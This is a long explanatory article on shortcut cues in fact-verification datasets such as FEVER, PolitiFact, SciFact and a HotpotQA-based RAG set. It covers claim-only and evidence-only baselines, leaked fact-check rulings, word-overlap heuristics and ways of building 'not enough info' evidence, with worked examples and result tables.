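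Some of the differences between FEVER's training and development sets come from their label shares. Refuted claims make up 20.5% of the training set and 33.3% of the development set, so a phrase that points to *refuted* equally strongly in both will have a higher refuted share in the development set. For "did not", adjusting for the label shares alone raises the refuted share from 0.83 to 0.90, the measured value. Supported claims fall from 55.0% to 33.3%, which lowers the supported share of phrases that point to *supported*. Schuster and colleagues conclude that the supported cues carry over less well than the refuted ones, since "least one", for example, drops from 0.90 to 0.77, but the change in label shares alone predicts a drop to 0.79. For eight of the ten supported bigrams they list, the same calculation comes within about 0.06 of the measured share, so most of these cues are about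 as strong in the development set as in training.

The cues for NEI are less stable. Several are names, such as "Wyatt Earp" and "Will Ferrell", which never occur in the development set.

Using the 1,000 highest-ranked bigrams for each label, Schuster and colleagues estimated that such phrases could affect 34.3% of the refuted claims in the development set, 32.8% of the supported claims and 16.2% of the NEI claims. A program that got all of these right and guessed at random on the rest would reach only about 52% accuracy. To reach 61.7%, BERT must also use rarer phrases, longer patterns or world knowledge from pretraining.

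### Does the model simply know the answers?

BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence. Given only the claim that Telemundo broadcasts in English, BERT might reject it because it memorized information from the Wikipedia article. That would still not be verification, but it would be a different problem from telltale wording, and better-written claims would not fix it.

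To separate the effect of prior knowledge about words from that of patterns in the dataset, Schuster and colleagues trained two claim-only versions of InferSent, an older sentence classifier that starts from one vector per word. One version started from GloVe vectors, which are computed from a large body of text and place words with similar uses close together. The other started from random vectors, which carry no information about the words. The GloVe version scored 57.3%, 24 points above always guessing the same verdict, and the random version scored 54.1%, 21 points above it, so most of the gain did not depend on prior knowledge about words.

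This shows that a model can learn most of the shortcut from FEVER's training claims alone. It shows less about BERT, which scored 4.4 points higher than the GloVe version. Those points could come from remembered facts or from a better grasp of wording, and the experiment does not separate the two. GloVe vectors also hold far fewer facts than a modern language model.

Models that receive the evidence can also rely on cues in the claim's wording. On a small test set that Schuster and colleagues wrote so that the wording didn't reveal the label, NSMN's accuracy on supported and refuted claims was 58.7%, compared with 81.8% on FEVER's own claims. Eisenschlos and colleagues instead split existing claims, excluding NEI, by whether a claim-only model labels them correctly. A BERT model with gold evidence was right on 97.1% of the claims that the claim-only model gets right and 79.3% of those it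 gets wrong. The wording may be leading BERT to the wrong label in the second group, though those claims could also be harder to check for other reasons.

### Claim-only scores on other datasets

Thorne and Vlachos (2020) found more mixed results across datasets in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, once on claims alone and once on claims paired with their second text. MultiFC, a large collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, is the source of Hansen and colleagues' Snopes and PolitiFact claims. Liar-Plus pairs PolitiFact claims with text from the fact-checking article.

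| Dataset | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy, claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three labels | 61.50% | 88.93% |
| FEVER, without NEI | 79.09% | 92.24% |
| MultiFC | 46.02% | 44.83% |
| Liar-Plus | 28.74% | 20.48% |
| Liar-Plus, two labels | 72.59% | 70.48% |

On FEVER, the evidence adds 27 points. That is a much wider gap than the 8 points between BERT and NSMN, and all of the widening is on the evidence side. The claim-only score hardly changed between the two papers, from 61.7% to 61.5%, although RoBERTa is the stronger model, so the limit probably lies in how much the claims give away. (The 88.93% has a weakness of its own, because the evidence that Thorne and Vlachos supplied for the NEI claims was random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page.)

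On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim-only model did better. Thorne and Vlachos argue that the second text in these datasets is not really evidence, and that only FEVER requires a model to use its second text. They think FEVER's claims leak their labels because annotators took shortcuts, while the leak in the claims collected for MultiFC and Liar-Plus reflects political viewpoints, which they consider less of a problem.

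Their first explanation does not fit Liar-Plus well. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, surveyed the evidence in 16 datasets and rated the Liar-Plus texts as sufficient to justify the verdict, because they come from the article that published the verdict. A model that reads both the claim and the evidence has all the information the claim-only model has, so in principle it can always match the claim-only model. If it scores 8 points lower even though the evidence is useful, something went wrong in training. So when a claim-only model beats a model that also reads the evidence, it can mean that the evidence is useless, that the second model failed to learn from it, or both.

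Thorne and Vlachos write that accuracy should be 33% if claims and labels are unrelated. That holds for FEVER's three balanced labels but not for the other rows. PolitiFact uses six labels, so 28.74% on Liar-Plus may be further above chance level than it looks. For the two-label version, which leaves out the neutral claims, chance level is probably nearer 58%, if the labels are distributed as in Hansen and colleagues' PolitiFact claims.

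Claims written under different rules are less predictive of the verdict on their own. On FM2, where about half the claims are true, the claim-only BERT of Eisenschlos and colleagues scored 61.9%, compared with 79.1% on FEVER without NEI. On *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds tables as evidence, a claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for always guessing the same label.

SciFact, a dataset of biomedical claims that experts wrote and negated by hand, lies somewhere in between. The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a claim-only model that scored well above the majority and random baselines on it. The same model scored close to chance on SciFact when trained on automatically generated claims instead. The thesis takes this as a sign that the generated claims lack the label-associated bias of the originals, but this is weak evidence,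 because the model could also score close to chance if the generated claims contained telltale phrases that SciFact doesn't share.

The newest comparison, by Usmanova and colleagues, covers four datasets. They trained claim-only models that range from logistic regression over word frequencies to Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts, and set them against systems that retrieve their own evidence. The best macro-F1 of each kind, in percent, was:

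| Dataset | Random labels | Best model trained on claims only | Best system with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.8 | 48.2 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 43.8 | 70.0 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 60.7 | 32.0 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |

ClimateCheck pairs climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts as evidence. Models that never saw an abstract scored nearly twice as high as the best system that searched for them, which did no better than random labels. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to the search. The collection has 394,269 abstracts, written in a very different style from the posts, and no method found more than 12% of the relevant ones among its first five results. Bad evidence lowered the accuracy of two Llama language models by 19 and 24 points compared with no evidence.

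The comparison is also uneven because the claim-only models in the table had trained on ClimateCheck's own labels, while the systems with evidence had not. Those systems were either general language models or entries built for the AVeriTeC competition, so they had no chance to learn the label shares or the annotators' habits. The 28-point gain over random labels is good evidence that the claims leak their labels, but we can infer little from it about how a system that trained on the same data and found the right abstracts would compare. The two kinds of system are tied on ClimateFEVER, where the labels are not very reliable. Usmanova and colleagues treat any gap under about five points as noise.

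### Models that read only the evidence

The evidence-only test looks stranger, since a model has to give a verdict on a claim it has never seen. Hansen and colleagues tried it on their PolitiFact and Snopes claims, with the top ten Google snippets as evidence. They used three types of model: a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) over word frequencies, an LSTM (a neural network that reads words in order) with GloVe vectors, and BERT. Each type came in three versions that received the claim, the snippets or both. They trained on 70% of the claims, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. The macro-F1 scores were:

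| Model | PolitiFact: claim | PolitiFact: evidence | PolitiFact: both | Snopes: claim | Snopes: evidence | Snopes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, BERT got its best score, 0.359, from the snippets alone, and adding the claim lowered its score by 0.067. For the other two model types, adding the claim to the snippets made almost no difference. With six labels, a program that ignores its input should score about 0.17, so all nine models were getting some useful information from their input.

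The Snopes results are less clear. On macro-F1, the evidence-only models match or slightly beat those given both the claim and the evidence, but a lead of 0.008 on about a thousand test claims is too small to be meaningful. On micro-F1, all three model types do best with both texts. BERT, for example, scores 0.556 with both and 0.531 with evidence alone. None of these models is as accurate as always answering "false", so the results can hardly show whether the models reason about the evidence.

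Hansen and colleagues then removed the snippets one by one, starting from either the top or the bottom of Google's ranking. The random forest and the LSTM given both the claim and the snippets quickly got worse. BERT given both barely changed, so it had been relying mostly on the claim. That helps explain why it did so much worse than BERT given only the snippets. For all models, losing the top snippets hurt more than losing the bottom ones, so Google's ranking reflects how useful the snippets are for predicting the verdict.

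Hansen and colleagues conclude that the snippets alone carry a strong signal, which depends on how the search engine responds to true and false claims. A change in the search engine could then change a model's accuracy even if the claims and the facts stay the same. They illustrate a more basic problem with the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", for which a search could well return the same pages. An evidence-only model would then receive the same input for both claims and give them the same verdict, so it would get one wrong. Such a model can do well on a dataset only because the dataset rarely contains both claims in such a pair, and because real searches for true and false claims tend to bring up different pages.

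### Tone as an explanation

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Are current models "fact-checking" or "gut-checking"?*, suspected that those pages differ in writing style. False claims might lead to pages with more emotional language, and a model could learn to react to the tone. Using Hansen and colleagues' BERT model and the same two sources, they tried to remove the style from the text. One method kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, another deleted very common words such as "we" and "will", and a third used a neural model to rewrite the text in a more formal or less formal style. They also built a version of BERT with an extra input that measures eight emotions, such as anger and trust, from a word list. For each method, they compared a model given both the claim and the evidence with one given only the evidence.

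| Method | Snopes: both texts | Snopes: lead over evidence alone | PolitiFact: both texts | PolitiFact: lead over evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 0.295 | −0.003 | 0.282 | −0.038 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives only | 0.340 | +0.046 | 0.285 | −0.022 |
| Common words deleted | 0.304 | +0.043 | 0.303 | −0.023 |
| Both filters | 0.312 | +0.012 | 0.290 | −0.003 |
| Emotion intensities added | 0.344 | +0.038 | 0.318 | −0.015 |

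Kelk and colleagues take the positive numbers for Snopes as confirmation that the model had relied on style and now needs the claim. Their scores support this only in part. If the model had relied on style, removing it should hurt the evidence-only model. Deleting common words did, lowering its score from about 0.298 to 0.261. But keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives left its score almost unchanged at 0.294, and the model with both claim and evidence took the lead because its own score improved. On PolitiFact, the evidence-only model stayed ahead whatever they did. The scores are also low for a task with three labels, which is how many they say they merged the verdicts into. Guessing in proportion to the label shares would score about 0.33, so either the scores refer to the original, finer labels or most of these models learned almost nothing.

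### Evidence that repeats a published ruling

A simpler explanation is that many snippets state the verdict outright. Hansen and colleagues' data excludes the site that checked the claim, but other fact-checkers may have checked the same claim, and news sites, blogs and social media repeat the verdicts. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) gives the same two reasons why excluding a claim's own fact-check is not enough.

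Glockner and colleagues call such evidence *leaked*, meaning that it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim. In two examples from MultiFC, a model could work out the label from leaked evidence without seeing the claim. One claim is that Google Earth found an SOS from a woman stranded on a deserted island, and its evidence includes a snippet from the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction that calls the story a hoax. The other is that the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group, and its evidence includes a Pinterest page that mentions "fake news reports" about the will.

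To measure how common leaked evidence is, Glockner and colleagues searched the evidence for 16,244 false or misleading MultiFC claims. They flagged a snippet if its address belonged to one of 19 fact-checking organisations or if its text matched a pattern such as "hoax", "rumor", "debunk" or "snopes". They flagged at least one snippet for 69.7% of the claims. Checking by hand, they found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 claims with flagged snippets and 32 of 100 claims without. Combining these rates suggests that about 77% of the claims have leaked evidence.

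Leaks are this common partly because false claims often have no evidence against them except fact-checks. For example, one rumour held that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks, and nobody had any reason to publish a denial before a fact-checker looked into it. Among the 100 unflagged claims, only 15 had any refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check. Glockner and colleagues surveyed ten datasets with real-world false claims and found that the evidence in each either leaked the verdict or was not enough to justify it.

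They also retrained an evidence-only BERT on Hansen and colleagues' data splits. With only the snippets' text, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.355 on PolitiFact, close to the original 0.359. Adding the snippets' titles raised this to 0.520, so the 2021 result had understated how well evidence alone could predict the verdict. The model's success depended almost entirely on leaks. It was right on 59.2% of the PolitiFact test claims with flagged snippets and 23.0% of those without, where always answering "half-true" would have been right on 21.8%.

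Those two groups contain different claims, so Glockner and colleagues ran a cleaner test on claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets. They gave the model one kind at a time:

| Claims with both kinds of snippet | Leaked snippets only | Unleaked snippets only | Claim-only model | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (2,103 claims) | 57.6% | 25.8% | about 29% | 19.9% |
| Snopes (481 claims) | 71.9% | 60.5% | about 70% | 73.4% |

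On PolitiFact, accuracy falls by more than half when the leaked snippets are removed, and the model then does worse than one that reads only the claim. On Snopes, leaked snippets mostly push the model towards "false", which is already the most common label, and nothing beats always guessing the same label. The test may slightly underestimate how useful the unleaked snippets are. The model was trained on evidence full of rulings, so it had little need to learn subtler cues, and a model trained only on unleaked snippets might predict more accurately from them.

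These results also suggest why Kelk and colleagues' filters could not close the gap on PolitiFact. A filter that keeps nouns, verbs and adjectives still keeps "hoax" and "false".

Relying on published rulings is sometimes reasonable. Many false claims recur, and a tool that recognizes a repeated claim and finds the old fact-check would be useful, as Glockner and colleagues point out. But the tool's score on such claims doesn't show that it could judge a new claim that has no ruling yet.

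### PolitiFact with the fact-checks filtered out

In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) returned to PolitiFact with stricter rules for evidence. They collected 17,856 claims by public figures and retrieved the top ten search results for each. They excluded results from a list of well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words like "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk", which left 667 claims with no evidence. They then trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that can process much longer texts, adding one kind of input at a time.

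| Input | Accuracy, five labels | Accuracy, three labels | Accuracy, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 29.3% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Claim | 29.6% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| + context, such as a speech or interview | 33.8% | 49.9% | 63.6% |
| + speaker | 35.0% | 53.0% | 65.2% |
| + filtered evidence | 39.2% | 55.9% | 71.8% |

A model that sees only the claim barely beats the constant guess with five labels, but beats it by 14 points with two. Knowing the speaker helps a little in both cases, as one would expect if some politicians make more false claims than others. Adding the filtered evidence to the claim and speaker gives a modest further gain of 3 to 7 points.

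The filter probably misses some leaks, since Glockner and colleagues' longer list of patterns missed them in about a third of the claims they checked by hand. It also lets through later news. For example, one claim comes from a *New York Times* editorial of June 2017 that linked a political map circulated by Sarah Palin's organisation to a shooting. One of the snippets retrieved for this claim dates from August 2017 and is about the correction the newspaper had since published. The snippet is not a fact-check, but it settles the claim just as well, and it did not exist when the editorial appeared.

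Sahitaj and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered snippets alone, and Usmanova and colleagues did not include an evidence-only model in their comparison. The answer to whether search results without the rulings still predict PolitiFact's verdicts when the claim is withheld therefore depends on Glockner and colleagues' 2022 test. The model in that test was trained on evidence that still contained the rulings.

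## Word overlap between claim and evidence, and the NEI label

The similarity baseline uses only the similarity between claim and evidence, not their text, so it cannot pick up telltale phrases or leaked rulings. If it predicts verdicts well, the dataset's labels must correlate with that similarity. The NEI label is often the main reason they do, because dataset builders have to choose the evidence for NEI claims themselves.

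### Measuring how alike two texts are

*Token overlap* is the share of the claim's tokens (here, words and numbers) that also occur in the evidence. A variant, *Jaccard similarity*, divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two texts together, so it falls when the evidence is long.

*TF-IDF cosine similarity* gives rare words more weight than common ones. The name combines term frequency, how often a word occurs in the text, with inverse document frequency, which is higher the fewer texts contain the word:

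weight of a word = occurrences in the text × log(N / n)

N is the number of texts in some large collection, and n is the number of them that contain the word. The cosine then compares the weights in the claim with those in the evidence:

cosine = sum of (claim weight × evidence weight) / (√(sum of squared claim weights) × √(sum of squared evidence weights))

It is 1 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common.

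*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova et al., 2022) reprints a refuted FEVER claim that is a good test of word overlap: "Uranium-235 was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster in 2005." The evidence, from the page on uranium-235, is "It was discovered in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster." With the page title added to the evidence, as is usual for FEVER, eight of the claim's nine tokens appear in it, so the overlap is 8/9, or 0.89. The Jaccard similarity is 8/11, or 0.73.

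Computing the cosine requires word counts from a collection. The counts below are invented for a collection of a million sentences, and the logarithms are base 10, so that the weights are round numbers.

| Words | Sentences containing each word (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| was, by, in, it | 100,000 | 1 |
| found, before | 10,000 | 2 |
| discovered, Arthur, Jeffrey, 1935, 1940, 2005 | 1,000 | 3 |
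| uranium-235, Dempster | 10 | 5 |

The squared weights of the eight shared words add up to 80. The claim also contains "2005", which brings its total to 89, and the evidence also contains "it" and "1935", which bring its total to 90. The cosine is 80 / √(89 × 90), or 0.89. The second row of the next table gives the same measures for a made-up claim that the evidence supports.

| Claim | Correct label | Token overlap | Jaccard | TF-IDF cosine |
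|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster in 2005 | refuted | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Arthur Jeffrey Dempster found uranium-235 before 1940 | supported | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The false claim is closer to the evidence than the true claim on all three measures. The gap is smallest for the cosine, because most of the words the true claim shares with the evidence are rare.

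### The overlap rule

The shortcut is to answer "supported" if the claim and evidence are very similar and NEI if they are not. Atanasova and colleagues' figures for FEVER show why this can work. The average overlap between claim and evidence is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for NEI claims. Individual claims can be far from these averages, as the uranium claim is. The NEI figure also depends on which sentences were supplied as evidence.

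Some of this correlation is legitimate. A sentence usually shares words with a claim that states the same fact, while a sentence that refutes the claim has to differ from it somewhere. A sentence that shares no words with the claim can rarely settle it, so NEI is usually the right answer there. A perfect fact-checker's verdicts would therefore also correlate with overlap. But people who write claims while looking at a source sentence tend to copy from it, which makes the correlation stronger than necessary. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, told their writers to avoid copying for this reason.

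Whether trained models follow the rule is harder to establish. Atanasova and colleagues took claims from FEVER and two other datasets that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) had all labelled correctly, and removed a sentence or phrase from the evidence. They asked crowd workers whether the remaining evidence was still enough. In 1,000 cases where all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient, the workers disagreed in 430. In another 1,000 cases where all three switched to NEI, the workers agreed in 972. When the models agreed with each other, they were therefore much more likely to be wrong in giving a verdict than in choosing NEI.

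Word overlap could explain why models overlook missing evidence, since evidence that has lost one phrase still shares most of its words with the claim. In one example, BERT answered "supported" for a claim naming Atlantic Records as the original label of a Celine Dion album, although the evidence gave only the album's release date. But there is little direct support for this explanation. After Atanasova and colleagues retrained the models to notice missing evidence, the average overlap in the FEVER cases the models labelled NEI rose only from 63% to 65%. Another test paired each claim with evidence for a different claim, chosen to share as many words as possible. The original models still correctly answered NEI for 82% to 85% of the FEVER claims, so they were not relying on word overlap alone.

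Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples from LLMAggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine datasets, and sorted the reasoning into six types. The most common type by far was finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim directly. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, though one dataset required it for about half of its examples. They dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the dataset's label, which probably removed many of the hard ones and made the benchmark look easier than it is.

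They also trained a small verifier on this reasoning. Its most common error on LLMAggreFact, affecting 5.3% of all examples, was to answer "supported" because the texts shared many words. Failing to combine information from several sentences came second, at 4.6%. On SciFact, its typical error was to reject a claim because the evidence did not spell out every part of it. Whether word overlap misleads a model therefore depends on the kind of text as well as the model.

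### FEVER's two ways of supplying NEI evidence

FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for NEI claims. *CFEVER* (2024) describes a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER that keeps this practice. *FEVEROUS* required annotators to record the most relevant information they found even for NEI claims.

FEVER's NEI claims have no evidence, so to train classifiers on them, Thorne and colleagues substituted either a sentence drawn at random from all of Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their TF-IDF search ranked closest to the claim. They trained two classifiers with each substitute. The simpler one was a small neural network that used word frequencies and the TF-IDF cosine between claim and evidence. The stronger one was an attention model, which matches words in the claim with words in the evidence before classifying the claim. They tested both first with gold evidence and then in the full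 pipeline, where the system had to find the evidence sentences itself.

| Classifier | NEI evidence in training | Accuracy with gold evidence | Full pipeline, label only | Full pipeline, label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Attention model | nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |
| Simple network | random sentence | 73.81% | 40.63% | 19.42% |
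| Simple network | nearest page | 65.13% | 41.86% | 19.04% |

With gold evidence, training on random sentences gives scores 7 to 9 points higher. That test was easier, though, because the NEI claims still needed substitute evidence, and a random sentence has so little to do with its claim that these pairs can be identified by the difference in topic alone. A side experiment by Thorne and colleagues shows that a model may learn little else. When they gave the attention model whole gold pages instead of single sentences, the version trained on random evidence labelled 69.05% of claims correctly, with near-perfect recall on NEI. Since NEI claims are a third of the set, it must have been right on only about 54% of the supported and refuted claims, where guessing between those two labels would give 50%.

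In the full pipeline, NEI claims also come with on-topic evidence, because the search returns the five sentences most similar to each claim from the five closest pages. A model trained with random sentences as the evidence for NEI claims has seen on-topic evidence only with supported and refuted claims, so it answers "supported" or "refuted" when it should answer NEI. Thorne and colleagues confirmed this by analyzing the models' errors and finding that training on random sentences lowered recall on NEI claims.

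This explains the direction of the reversal but not its size. On labels alone, the attention model trained on nearest pages leads by only 1.7 points. Its lead grows to 9 points under the FEVER score, which requires correct evidence for supported and refuted claims but not for NEI claims. The attention model trained on random sentences got fewer NEI claims right and more supported and refuted claims right, but it often had the wrong sentences for the latter. It labelled 26.8% of all claims correctly but received no credit because it lacked the right evidence, compared with 19.5% for the model trained on nearest pages. The simple network shows almost no difference between the two methods under the FEVER score, so the large reversal is specific to the attention model under that score. For both models, however, the test with gold evidence overstated how good the random method was, and the method's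 lead did not hold in the full pipeline.

### Near misses as NEI evidence

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, repeated the comparison with newer models and more ways of supplying the evidence. They used SciFact and kept the supported and refuted claims comparable, changing only what stood as evidence for the NEI claims. Their five options were:

- a placeholder, meaning a fixed marker or an empty field
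- random evidence from an unrelated claim or document
- sentences from predictable positions in a document
- "near misses", passages that a keyword search called BM25 (a refinement of TF-IDF) ranks high for the claim but that do not settle it
- text from a paper cited for the claim, leaving out the passages that decide it

They trained a separate model on each kind, using DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and tested every model on all five kinds. They also tested the models on 54 NEI examples from the last two kinds, which two annotators had confirmed to be related to the claim but insufficient.

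| NEI evidence in training | NEI F1 on the same kind | NEI F1 on near misses | Recall on the 54 checked examples | Share of the 54 called supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.870 |
| Predictable positions | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.907 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.216 | 0.574 |
| Near misses | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.691 | 0.142 |
| Cited paper | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.074 |

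The model trained on random evidence identifies NEI examples of that kind almost perfectly, but it finds only about a fifth of the human-checked NEI examples. It labels more than half of them supported, as the overlap rule predicts. Random evidence contains about 9% of a claim's words on average, while the near misses and cited passages that passed the human check contain about 48%. A model can learn to recognize unusually low overlap without learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

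The choice of overlap measure can change which evidence looks more similar to the claim. Qiu and colleagues also built NEI examples from single sentences of the same document as the deciding evidence. These sentences contain 23% of the claim's words, so by token overlap they are less similar to the claim than the near misses and cited passages. By Jaccard similarity they are more similar, at 0.098 against 0.053, because they are about 24 tokens long, while the near misses and cited passages average 217. A baseline that uses only one of these measures could miss a shortcut that the other would reveal.

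Evidence length can also be a shortcut. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognized none of the 54 checked examples but 90% of the short same-document ones. By the published averages, the evidence for supported and refuted claims is about 265 tokens long, while a placeholder has two, so the model had probably learned that short evidence means NEI. Models can learn other things from placeholders too. RoBERTa trained the same way recognized 53% of the short examples, and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, recognized none.

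Training on harder evidence helped, but the recall column overstates the gain, because a model can raise its recall on NEI by answering NEI more often. The macro-F1 scores imply that, when each model was tested on its own kind of test set, the near-miss model had an average F1 of about 0.46 on supported and refuted claims and the cited-paper model about 0.29, against 0.58 for the model trained on random evidence. So the harder evidence made the other two labels harder to learn, at least with SciFact's small number of training claims. Mixing all five kinds of evidence gave the best result, with a recall of 0.915 on the checked examples.

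A language model can be free of this problem until it is fine-tuned on such data. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B found 96% of the checked examples, partly because it overused NEI, giving that label to 45% of all claims when 34.5% had it. After fine-tuning with placeholders, it found 1%. After fine-tuning on the mixture, it found 86% and was much better at recognizing refuted claims.

Qiu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a subset of FEVER, using only measures of length and overlap as input and near misses as the NEI evidence. Its F1 on NEI fell as the substitute evidence in the test set came closer to the claim, from 0.77 with placeholders to 0.54 with random evidence and 0.41 with near misses.

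Evidence that is similar to the claim may support or refute it, which would make the NEI label wrong. Qiu and colleagues had annotators check 250 near misses and cited passages, of which 5.6% supported the claim and 5.2% refuted it. Such errors are less likely with FEVER's nearest-page method because its annotators had already looked for evidence that would support or refute the claim, although volunteers later found some they had missed. Random sentences are almost always correctly labelled NEI, but they are so easy to spot that a model learns little from them.

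### The SURE-RAG audit

In *SURE-RAG*, the same three researchers (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) ran a fuller set of shortcut baselines for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using passages found by a search. They built a verifier that reads the question, the answer and the passages and decides whether the passages support the answer, refute it or are insufficient. DeBERTa first judges each passage separately. A simple classifier then combines these judgements, using features such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and how much the passages disagree.

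They compared this system with several baselines, including the majority label, the claim alone, the evidence alone, the length of the texts alone and the overlap alone. To summarize the comparison they defined an *artifact ratio*:

artifact ratio = best macro-F1 of any shortcut baseline / macro-F1 of the system

A ratio of 1 or more means some shortcut does at least as well as the system. A low ratio means the tested shortcuts cannot explain most of the system's score.

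Qiu and colleagues first adapted SciFact as a test set, treating each claim as an answer to a generic question and pairing it with full, partial, irrelevant, or related but insufficient evidence. The ratios for the individual baselines were 0.92 for the claim alone, 1.21 for length, 1.29 for the evidence alone and 1.41 for overlap, where a ratio above 1 means the baseline beat the system. Because the last three beat the system without being able to compare the texts' meaning, Qiu and colleagues kept the set only as a cautionary example.

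A ratio above 1 can come from a dataset with shortcuts, a weak system or both. The claim-only ratio suggests that the system was also weak here. Each claim appears with several kinds of evidence and so with different labels, so a model that reads only the claim should score poorly, but it reached 92% of the system's score.

The main test set has 4,026 examples built from 900 questions in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose questions need facts from more than one passage. To make an answer unsupported, the researchers removed a necessary fact, replaced the evidence with related passages that lack the decisive link, or left only distracting passages. To make an answer refuted, they kept the evidence and changed the answer, for instance by swapping a name or shifting a date. They banned refutations that only put "not" before the answer, because these would have recreated a phrase that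 gives away the label in FEVER.

| System on the HotpotQA-based set | Macro-F1 | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0.555 |
| Word frequencies of all texts | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.310 | 0.585 |
| Overlap only | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| DeBERTa, averaged over passages | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| DeBERTa, all passages at once | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.873 |
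| SURE-RAG | 0.895 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.888 |

The artifact ratio, which is the macro-F1 of word overlap alone divided by that of SURE-RAG, is 0.610 / 0.895, or 0.68. Qiu and colleagues call this a moderate risk. The ratio overstates how well overlap does because it is measured from zero, while a program that ignores its input can expect a macro-F1 of about 0.33 on three labels. Overlap alone scores 0.28 above that level and SURE-RAG scores 0.56 above it, so overlap accounts for about half of the system's gain over blind guessing. Overlap also does nearly as well as averaging DeBERTa's judgements over the passages.

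Part of SURE-RAG's score came from the way the set was built. One of its features used retrieval scores that the researchers generated while constructing the examples, and a real search engine would not supply these scores. Without these scores, the macro-F1 fell to 0.837, which would make the ratio 0.73.

Word overlap identifies refuted answers surprisingly well, with an F1 of 0.68. This is probably because the name or date swapped in to create a refuted example usually does not appear in the evidence, while the rest of the question does, which gives these examples their own typical level of overlap. Partial and related evidence is harder to recognize because it can have almost any level of overlap.

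Qiu and colleagues also ran an *evidence-swap test*. They gave the system either the full evidence or a degraded version, compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer being supported, and counted a success if the probability was higher with the full evidence.

| Full evidence compared with | Average fall in the probability of "supported" | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial evidence | 0.42 | 100% |
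| Related but insufficient evidence | 0.77 | 100% |
| Irrelevant evidence | 0.80 | 100% |
| Refuting case | 0.74 | 96.8% |

In the first three rows the question and answer stay the same, so a system that relied only on the answer's wording would fail. In the last row the answer changes, given how the set was built. The test is much weaker at catching systems that rely on word overlap. Irrelevant passages share fewer words with the answer by design, and removing a necessary fact usually lowers the overlap too, so a program that only counted shared words would pass many of these pairs. The related but insufficient passages are the most informative comparison because the researchers chose some of them for their high overlap.

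The success criterion is also lenient, since the probability of "supported" could fall from 0.99 to 0.80 and count as a success even though the system would still give the wrong label. In work on NEI evidence, Qiu and colleagues used a stricter version that required the correct label both before and after the swap. SciBERT trained on near misses passed the lenient version on 73% of the pairs and the strict one on 29%.

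The researchers ran all of these checks on a dataset they built themselves, so they knew which shortcuts to look for but may have missed others. They asked GPT-4o to check 300 of the refuted examples, and it accepted 260. On this dataset, which is based on HotpotQA, SURE-RAG had a macro-F1 of 0.90 and GPT-4o had 0.73. The order reversed on HaluBench, a collection of AI-written answers, some faithful to their source and some not. There, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.74 for finding the unfaithful answers and SURE-RAG had 0.33. Qiu and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in topic, length and labelling. It is also consistent with SURE-RAG having learned how the HotpotQA-based dataset was made.

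### One changed name or number

The overlap rule fails most plainly on a claim that copies its evidence except for one detail, as the uranium claim does. Atanasova and colleagues reprint others that date the release of the film *Colombiana* to 2001 instead of 2011 and the end of North Vietnam to 1978 instead of 1976. No similarity threshold can separate such claims from true ones that paraphrase the evidence.

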